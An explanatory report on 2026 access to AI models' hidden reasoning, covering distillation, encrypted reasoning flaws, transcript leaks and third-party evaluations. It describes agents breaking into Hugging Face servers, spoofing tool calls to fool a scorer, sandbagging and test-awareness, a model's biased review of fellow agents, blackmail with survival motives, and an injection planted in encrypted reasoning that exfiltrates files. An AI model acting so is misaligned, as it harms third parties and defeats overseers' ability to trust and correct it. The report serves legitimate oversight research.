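On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

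These are Anthropic's own claims. The company says it identified the three with high confidence from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, and its post includes no response from the companies it named.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
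| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total, and Anthropic does not claim that it sought hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. Claude writes that text on request, so encrypting the original reasoning would not prevent this. Anthropic accuses only Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct the traces themselves, and does not reveal how many of the 3.4 million exchanges this involved or whether it worked.

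Even if every figure is right, most of the copying used answers, code and tool calls, which Anthropic has to show its customers. Hiding the reasoning can at best keep rivals from getting one especially useful part of the model's output.

Anthropic also warns that a model distilled by an outsider is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons. It accepts distillation as a normal way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. In the same post, it used the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

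There is a little outside evidence about Moonshot. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi-K3, a later Moonshot model, the opening words of reasoning they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8, and let it continue. Kimi-K3's reasoning and answers shifted towards Claude's style, and in some cases the answer nearly matched Claude's. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. The analysis was exploratory and does not show how Moonshot trained Kimi-K3, since a model could also pick up Claude's style from Claude-written text on the public web. It also has no bearing on Anthropic's figures.

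### What a rival gains without the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning protects a developer only if rivals learn much less from the rest of the output. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that returns answers and summaries of its reasoning.

The researchers trained a model to write out detailed reasoning for a question, given only the answer and a summary of the reasoning. Its training data came from models that show their full traces. They call this method Trace Inversion. They then applied it to GPT-5.4 mini's responses to 10,000 questions, which cost $173 to collect, and trained two small open-weight models (the students) on the answers and the reconstructed reasoning.

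The table shows how one student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored after different kinds of training. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. R1 is DeepSeek-R1, and R1-Weak is a much smaller model derived from it.

| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2% | 28.3% |
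| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Its answers, with reasoning reconstructed using R1-Weak | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| Its answers, with reasoning reconstructed using R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own answers and reasoning, with nothing from GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training on the best reconstruction raised the student's scores by 4.8 percentage points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the larger gains of 7.6 and 16.1 points over training on answers alone, which slightly lowered the student's scores.

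Much of that gain was available without copying OpenAI. The student did just as well on JEEBench when trained on R1's openly published reasoning, and only 3.8 points worse on MATH500. The other student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did better on both tests with R1's reasoning than with the reconstructions. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally strong, so a rival that already had R1 had little to gain from copying GPT-5.4 mini.

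The row for R1-Weak is closer to the situation that worries developers, in which a rival wants to copy a model much better than its own. Training on R1-Weak's own reasoning lowered the student's score to 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. Reconstructions that used R1-Weak raised the scores by only 2.0 and 3.3 points over those of the untrained student. On a programming test, none of the reconstructions from GPT-5.4 mini improved either student.

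Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with R1 as the target, pretending that its reasoning was hidden. This allows an estimate of what hiding is worth, because they could train the same student on the real traces:

| What the student received from R1 | JEEBench | Gain over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and real reasoning | 43.7% | 15.4 points |
| Answers and reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 36.3% | 8.0 points |
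| Answers and reasoning reconstructed from answers alone | 29.7% | 1.4 points |

Both reconstructions used R1-Weak. Hiding the traces cut the gain by about half, and withholding the summaries too removed most of the rest. (On MATH500 even the real reasoning added only one point, so that test is uninformative here.)

These experiments trained small student models on modest numbers of questions. In the GPT-5.4 mini experiment, raising the number of questions to 15,000 brought Qwen to 80.8% on MATH500, so a determined rival could do better than the results in the table. Still, the results support a limited version of the developers' case. Hiding the reasoning slows a rival whose own models are weak but does little against one that can use a strong open model.

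When a model's reasoning trace is hidden, a reconstruction of it is much less useful to a researcher than to a rival. Reconstructions made with R1-Weak were about 81% as long as R1's real traces and scored 53 out of 100 for overlap with their wording. Zhang and colleagues point out that this mismatch doesn't matter for training, as long as the student model improves. But someone who wants to know why an agent deleted the wrong files needs the actual reasoning, and a reconstruction provides only a plausible account of it.

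### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green was setting up an AI agent when he got an error message about a signature in a thinking block. He spent a weekend finding out why anyone would sign a model's thoughts, as he describes in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

Green could not read the encrypted part of a block, and the server rejected the request if he changed any of it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and even in other accounts. OpenAI's also accepted blocks from other models, while Anthropic's resisted this. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its users' reasoning. If so, that key also encrypted the reasoning for customers who forbid the company to store their data.

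A server might accept a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the model had read it. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. He sent the encrypted block to a new session in a different account, and the model produced the same number unprompted. But when he told a model to keep something out of its answer, it mostly did, even after he moved the block. He called the project mostly disappointing and suggested someone else might get further.

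Green also found that the amount of reasoning can reveal a secret. If a model has to reason longer when a hidden value is 1 than when it is 0, an outsider can infer the value from the length of the block, the token count or the response time. He recovered one byte of a secret in 80 trials. Better encryption would not fix this leak, because it comes from how much the model writes.

Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his test programs too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either, but might add a warning for programmers to its documentation. Green thought this was reasonable, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

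An earlier incident appears to conflict with Green's results. In February 2026, OpenAI's API rejected encrypted reasoning from users of the LiteLLM proxy who spread their requests over several OpenAI organisations. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) quotes the error message, which said that the block's organisation did not match the one making the request. OpenAI therefore already tied at least some blocks to a customer. Green's accounts may have belonged to the same organisation, or OpenAI may have applied the check only in some places. The second explanation fits better with another team's success in July at reading OpenAI reasoning from blocks that strangers had published.

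### The hidden reasoning becomes readable

That team, Panfilov and colleagues, recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. They could do this because the blocks were not tied to the conversation, account or model that had produced them.

To check the recovered text, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the company had counted. They report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, and 82 to 89% of the traces came within 5% of the original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary users received.

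Equal length does not prove equal content, as the two invented runs about the number 223 illustrate. The published transcripts the team later examined provide better evidence. Of the 704 private items they recovered from real users' hidden reasoning, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the conversation. A model making up the reasoning would be very unlikely to produce the right passwords and email addresses so often.

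The team also obtained both a summary and the reasoning behind it, a pairing that earlier comparisons of traces had lacked. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a 2025 AIME problem about the least total distance from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The summary describes an orderly solution, in which Claude applies the law of cosines to two triangles, finds that both have a right angle and sets up coordinates. The recovered trace begins, "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." Claude then starts on the triangles, breaks off several times to try to remember the answer, and attributes the problem to the 2019 exam.

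Claude had apparently seen the problem before, which would matter to anyone testing its mathematical ability. The summary conceals this, although its statements about the triangles are correct. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries, but only incidentally, so they give no rate.

Other traces were hard to read. One from GPT-5 contains sentences such as "Need actually do private reasoning, but not reveal." The team saw this style more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini.

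In one test, Claude gave a harmless answer about preventing car theft, while its hidden reasoning listed weaknesses that a thief could use. This supports OpenAI's 2024 argument for hiding untrained traces from users. Another finding counts against encryption. An attacker could plant a malicious instruction inside an encrypted block and share the transcript. When somebody else resumed the run, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier thought. In a demonstration, it wrote a program that edited a presentation as requested but also uploaded the file to the attacker. The user could not spot the instruction beforehand.

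### Private data in published transcripts

Developers and researchers publish transcripts of agent runs so that others can check or continue them, and many leave the encrypted blocks in. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such transcripts from the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. A language model searched the text for private information and flagged 1,028 blocks, or about 0.3%, but these were spread over 328 transcripts, or 4.9%.

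The paper's abstract gives 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to a service. The team's blog post gives 704 items. The figures differ because they cover different categories and different transcripts:

| Count | Kinds of item | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 367 | Personal data | All |
| 182 | Credentials | All |
| 912 | All three of the paper's categories | All |
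| 704 | All kinds of private item | Genuine user sessions only |

The two numbers in the abstract add up to 549, which apparently leaves 363 of the 912 items for the third category. Without benchmark runs, the team found 704 items, 208 fewer. The items from benchmark runs are often harmless, because some benchmarks give the agent a made-up person with a passport and a payment card. The genuine sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private encryption keys and 30 personal email addresses, along with names, postal addresses and other details.

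Of the 704 items, 640 were also in the visible conversation, so anyone who opened those transcripts could have found them without breaking any encryption. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some came from the model's memory of earlier sessions and that users had deleted others from the visible text. Nobody can check these 64 against the conversation, so a few could be mistakes in the recovery.

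Requests to clean up a project were a recurring cause. In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to remove the database password `maple-4471` from some code before publishing it. The agent reasons, "Replace maple-4471 in the settings file and the setup guide, then check the old logs," and edits the files correctly. The developer then searches the transcript for the password, replaces every match with asterisks and posts the transcript online. The search cannot match the copy in the agent's encrypted reasoning, so the published transcript still contains the password.

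The developer can't edit that copy out either. They don't know which block contains it, and the server would reject an altered block, so they can only keep each block whole or delete it. Panfilov and colleagues advise publishers to remove all reasoning blocks from a transcript if the agent had access to anything private. That covers most work on real projects. Anyone who has already published such blocks should treat any private information the model reasoned about as disclosed, and change any passwords it included.

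Deleting the blocks prevents anyone from resuming the run with its reasoning intact. It also doesn't remove the leaks from the visible text, where most of them were.

The team expects private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because agents that people run locally or inside a service are more likely to handle sensitive information. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts may therefore have copies of customers' details in a form its own staff can't search.

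### How Anthropic tied the blocks down

Panfilov and colleagues told the three AI companies, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. All the model developers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the attack no longer worked. In their blog post, the researchers attribute this largely to stricter checks on the blocks, such as tying each one to its conversation and model.

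Claude's published version of such a check is called preserved thinking. It took effect on 31 August, after the attack had stopped working, so Anthropic had probably made other repairs first. Anthropic mentions improved classifiers for detecting distillation and restrictions on moving reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones.

With preserved thinking, the signature on each of Claude's thinking blocks records the instructions, tool descriptions and messages that came before it. When the user's program sends the block back, the server checks that none of these has changed. If something has, the server rejects the request or, if the programmer has chosen this option, removes the affected blocks and lists them in its response. Anthropic wants to prevent people from taking reasoning that Claude produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set.

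The check allows a conversation to grow but not to change retroactively:

| Change since the last request | Are the later blocks still valid? |
|---|---|
| Add a message at the end | Yes |
| Change the effort level | Yes |
| Delete the oldest thinking blocks | Yes |
| Delete a thinking block from the middle | No |
| Correct a typing error in an earlier message | No |
| Update the time in the main instructions | No |
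| Rename a tool | No |
| Link to an image that has since changed | No |

Many ordinary programs make the edits in the lower half of the table. Some put the current time in the instructions for every request. Others add a reminder after a tool result and delete it on the next turn, or replace old messages with their own summary to save space. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits can be legitimate and offers alternatives, including a way to add instructions partway through a conversation. It recommends dropping the affected blocks only as a temporary fix, because Claude may then use many more tokens.

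A separate rule on four models ties each block to an account. Only the account that created the block, or an account linked to it, can use the reasoning inside. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically. If anyone else sends the block, the server drops it and continues without an error. Anthropic says the rule is meant to protect people who share or leak a transcript, and to stop distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after the company has banned the old ones.

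As of December 2026, these two rules applied as follows:

| Claude models | Check on earlier context | Limited to the creating account and linked ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. Older models, including Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are on neither list, so their users depend on repairs that Anthropic has described only in general terms.

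The account rule addresses the leak that Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated, since a stranger who downloads a transcript can no longer get Claude to use the reasoning in it. Publishing the blocks is still not safe, because the rule covers just four models and protects them only as long as the check works. Anthropic saw no security implications when Green reported the weakness, and a few months later another team used it to recover passwords.

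### Limits on models, and refusals

Anthropic also restricts which models can read another model's reasoning. In general, reasoning can pass from a weaker model to a stronger one but not the other way. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's API and Google's cloud, but no model outside the pair can read theirs. Opus 5.5 can read Sonnet 5.5's blocks on those services, but not the reverse. The server drops any block that the current model can't read.

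Some evidence suggests that this limit works. In the team's July 2026 tests, Fable 5 was the only Claude model whose blocks no other model could use. The team's comparison of recovered and original lengths also did not include Fable 5.

The remaining measure, the `reasoning_extraction` refusal, covers direct requests for Claude's internal reasoning. It applies to Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic tells users to instead read the thinking blocks, which contain at most a summary of the reasoning.

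### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published much less about its repairs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to its API, but has no entry between late May and mid-November about tying encrypted reasoning to a conversation, account or model. The check on organisations that LiteLLM's users ran into in February shows that OpenAI can enforce such a rule without listing it there, so a programmer may learn about it from the error message when a request fails.

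In September OpenAI released a test version of its Agents API, in which OpenAI manages a long-running session itself, though it did not present the API as a response to the attack. Panfilov and colleagues recommend keeping reasoning on the server too, which OpenAI's stateful API can already do, so that there is no encrypted copy to steal or to publish by accident. This requires the company to store much more data and does not suit customers who forbid storage.

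The team reports that the attack stopped working on Google's models but does not describe Google's fix separately. When the team tested these models in July, every one could use reasoning from all the others.

### What encryption cannot protect

Even if blocks are tied to their context, a successful jailbreak could still reveal the reasoning to the user, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason and warn users never to treat it as confidential storage. The leak through length that Green found would also remain.

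They also question whether all of it needs protecting, and suggest that companies might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that many more people could look for problems in it. The results from Trace Inversion give this some support, because Qwen learned little from GPT-5.4 mini that it could not have learned from R1's public reasoning. Once open models have caught up with an older commercial one, its developer has less to lose by showing how it reasons, though the safety objections to publishing traces would still apply.

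## Who can read raw reasoning at the end of 2026

Now that the companies have repaired their encryption, only their own staff and a few outside evaluators who sign agreements with them can read the raw reasoning of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Anyone else who wants complete reasoning has to use an open-weight model or one from a developer that returns the text, such as DeepSeek.

### Staff and customers

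Developers use reasoning traces to supervise their own models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, because the company can catch misbehaviour in the reasoning.

It is less clear whether a paying customer can still get raw traces by special agreement. Anthropic offered a Developer Mode through its sales team in May 2025, but in late November 2026 it did not mention that mode or any similar agreement on its main page about thinking. A private arrangement may still exist, though a researcher would have to negotiate one without published terms. OpenAI says its hosted models will not return raw reasoning "for the time being".

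Independent researchers with ordinary accounts get the same access as any other customer. The public can read only the excerpts that developers and evaluators choose to publish.

### Evaluators under agreement

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), several outside organisations could read GPT-5's reasoning directly when they tested it. METR and Apollo Research have used such access in their evaluations since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For a test of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors so that the institute could find the monitors' weaknesses more efficiently.

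In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the reasoning traces made a passing result less reassuring. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release, and then checked whether it failed on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. The model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

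METR used traces for a similar purpose when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. That estimate would be too low if the model had held back, so METR searched the traces for signs of sandbagging. It found none, but called this evidence weak. Traces don't show how a model was trained to write them, so METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

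OpenAI gave METR (2026) GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning traces through an API, along with a version of the model with fewer restrictions. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success, so METR did not consider either figure robust.

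METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and partly credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. It said a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to evade detection. METR said a traditional pre-release test could not settle whether a model had done so, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

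### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

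Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for the message board's address and provided 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The final set had about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning and many millions of tokens long.

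OpenAI chose the transcripts, but METR could partly check the selection. METR drew 100 random messages from a copy of the board, also supplied by OpenAI, and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The agents' reasoning showed that they had recognised the attack was outside their task, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. A list of commands would have shown the break-in but not the reason for it.

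In some runs, the list of commands was also false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make one tool call look like another. METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

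The agents did not seem inclined to falsify their reasoning. METR suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. If so, this practice kept the reasoning a more reliable record than the log of actions.

The investigators had the raw text, but no person could have read it all, so they depended on a model's summary for much of it. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the material, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models in the attack, and METR found that its analysis often favoured the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make the deception explicit.

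The Hugging Face incident had already led METR to list what such investigations need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what METR had in August.

| Access that METR recommends | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, most with small gaps |
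| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the attack and closed it to its own researchers as well.

### Who chooses the evidence and approves the report

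The terms of these independent evaluations differ. The least restrictive were for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control.

| Review | Raw reasoning received | Who chose it | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, late 2025 | Traces from the model | METR, through the tests it ran | Non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval |
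| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Traces from each company's most capable internal models | The companies supplied the models and METR ran tests | Companies could redact their own non-public information but not veto the report |
| Apollo on GPT-5.5, 2026 | Traces from Apollo's tests | Apollo, through the tests it ran | OpenAI's usual terms require its approval |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Traces through an API | METR, through the tests it ran | Non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval |
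| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI, by keyword search | Thirty raw excerpts, and OpenAI could redact other non-public information |

In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and evaluators must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it checks the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the Sol review, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not judge its conclusions about risk, and METR did not change any of them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the review as formal oversight.

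The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto it, but each could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of its own information, so a reader would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left.

The limit on excerpts in the Hugging Face report makes METR's interpretation harder to check. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others, marking them with curly brackets, and the public can't compare those paraphrases with the original text.

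METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies informally limits what it publishes. For that reason, the Frontier Risk Report omits some unflattering claims that METR could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. When METR wrote about Hugging Face, it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It stands by its conclusions in both reports.

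### Why researchers also need to change the reasoning

Reading a trace shows what the model wrote, but not which parts affected the answer. Researchers find that out by changing the trace partway through and letting the model continue.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They then tested the traces sentence by sentence:

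1. Keep the trace up to the sentence, delete the rest, and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, since these put the deleted idea straight back.
3. Restore the original sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
4. Compare the answers with and without the sentence.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

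importance = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

*a* stands for each possible answer, *p(a)* is how often the model gives that answer without the sentence, and *q(a)* is how often it does so with the sentence. A result of 0 means the sentence made no difference.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The model at first headed for 20. Suppose that it then writes, "Wait, check the first digit." With that sentence, 90 of 100 continuations answer 19 and 10 answer 20. Without it, 30 answer 19 and 70 answer 20. (The sentence and the counts are invented.) The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

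Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make a plan or express doubt generally matter more than calculations. Calculations seemed to matter most when they used an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and adds "Therefore, the final answer is" to make it answer immediately. The two results are compatible, because a calculation can settle the answer and still be inevitable once the model has chosen its plan. The older method detects the calculation's effect but not that of the plan that led to it.

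Resampling can also show that an apparent motive in a trace had little effect on what the model did. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models in a scenario where the model could blackmail a man over an affair. Some traces contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers removed these lines and kept them from reappearing, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, and the importance of such lines was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had more effect and were harder to remove, because the models tended to write them again.

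The result also depends on how researchers edit the reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect. Similar sentences that the model had generated at that point worked much better, and some of them stopped the blackmail completely. A model may ignore an inserted sentence that doesn't fit its train of thought, so a failed edit is poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

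Their last method moves reasoning from one prompt to another. A model saw a question with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and gave that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers pasted the first sentence of its trace under the same question with no hint, ran the model 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often. No single sentence reveals this influence, so someone reading the trace would probably miss it.

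### What Claude's API allows

Nearly every step of these experiments fails on Anthropic's current models.

| Step | Result on current Claude models |
|---|---|
| Divide the raw trace into sentences | Impossible, because users get at most a summary |
| Write the start of a reply for the model to continue (prefilling) | Error on Claude 4.6 and later models, and on earlier ones while thinking is on |
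| Replace a sentence in the reasoning | Impossible, because the real text is in the encrypted copy |
| Move reasoning to a different prompt | Rejected or dropped where preserved thinking ties a block to its context |
| Use the sampling settings from *Thought Anchors* | Error |
| Run the same prompt 100 times | Works |

Sampling settings control the randomness in a model's choice of each token. Losing them is the least serious of these obstacles, because Claude can still give varied responses to the same prompt, although researchers can't adjust the amount of variation or match it to another model's. Anthropic first rejects these settings on every Claude model in the API version dated 21 October 2026.

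The checks on context also stop the experiment with the professor's hint, which requires the very move that preserved thinking is designed to detect.

Researchers can still run coarser experiments. The check covers what came before a thinking block, so a researcher can stop an agent run at a tool call, return the same block with two different tool results, and compare what Claude does next over many repetitions. Outside tool use, they can also remove all the reasoning from earlier turns and see whether Claude's next answer changes. Because these tests treat the hidden reasoning as a single unit, they could show that it affected what Claude did, but not whether the plan, the doubt or the remark about survival was responsible.

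### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers can read or change an open-weight model's reasoning without anyone's permission. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 without DeepSeek's involvement, but tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. Researchers can also test OpenAI's gpt-oss without OpenAI's involvement. Panfilov and colleagues could write the opening of Kimi-K3's reasoning themselves, but nobody could do this with Claude through Anthropic's API.

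Open-weight models are useful for developing methods and for testing general claims, such as the claim that a stated motive is always the real one, which a single counterexample would refute. They are less useful for predicting what a particular closed model does.

The models in these experiments were mostly much smaller than commercial ones, and their developers trained them differently. The model in *Thought Anchors* learned to reason partly by copying R1's traces, so its habits may reflect R1's style more than the steps it needs to solve a problem. GPT-6 Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so a planning sentence that is crucial to a small model might be optional for Astra, or might never appear.

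Resampling also works only where the outcome varies. For an experiment on job applications, Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because its decisions varied a lot. If a stronger model gives the same answer 100 times out of 100, the method has nothing to measure.

A substitute can't explain a particular incident either. OpenAI described the unreleased model that led the Hugging Face attack as unusually persistent, and research on gpt-oss would not reveal how that model became so.

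Outside researchers can check how well some results from open-weight models apply to closed ones. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with the scoring code. Researchers can run these on open-weight models and compare the scores with those OpenAI reports for its closed models. If both kinds of model respond similarly to longer reasoning or harder tasks, results from the open models are more likely to apply to the closed ones.

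### Proposals for wider access

**Vetted researcher programmes** would let approved academics read raw traces without a separate contract for every study. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* is a partial precedent. It invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next models before release. The best objection is security. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated environment so that models could reach the public internet.

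That incident is a better argument against letting more people run dangerous models than against letting them read stored text. Leaked text is still risky, because even a small archive could help a competitor. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a capable model with only 1,000 reasoning traces.

**Secure reading rooms** would keep the text on the developer's premises. METR's visits to OpenAI came close to this. In a week, a visitor could read only a tiny part of 1,300 transcripts that often run to millions of tokens each, so a reading room would need its own computing power and models to search the text, preferably not supplied by the company under review. It would also have to let visitors run experiments. For resampling, the developer could run an outsider's experiment and return only the counts of each answer, but the outsider would have to trust those counts.

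**Delayed release**, which Panfilov and colleagues suggest, would make the reasoning of older models public once it had lost most of its commercial value. This addresses the worry about competitors reasonably well. It does less about training pressure, because a company that knows it will publish a model's traces in two years has a reason to make them presentable now. Dangerous information in the traces could also still be dangerous when they are released.

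**Embedded evaluators**, proposed in September 2026, would work inside a company for a longer period. They could ask for new data when the first batch was inadequate, as METR did after its early visits to OpenAI. In a small precedent at Anthropic, a staff member initiated an embedded exercise in which outsiders tested the company's defences, and METR used the findings in its Frontier Risk Report. People who work inside a company at its invitation may become reluctant to criticise it, and METR has described feeling some of that pressure after six days on site. Fixed terms, a right to publish and a funder other than the company would reduce the pressure, but the company could still end any voluntary arrangement.

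**Legal duties** could give outside researchers access to raw reasoning. The closest thing to such a duty is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chain of thought where one is available. Models about as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. Signing is voluntary, and words such as "adequate" leave companies a lot of discretion. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to show anyone a reasoning trace.

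A stronger duty to disclose reasoning could also make the traces less reliable, because developers would have more reason to train them to look harmless if regulators could use them as evidence. A law would therefore have to cover how developers train the reasoning as well as who may read it, and outsiders cannot yet check the training.
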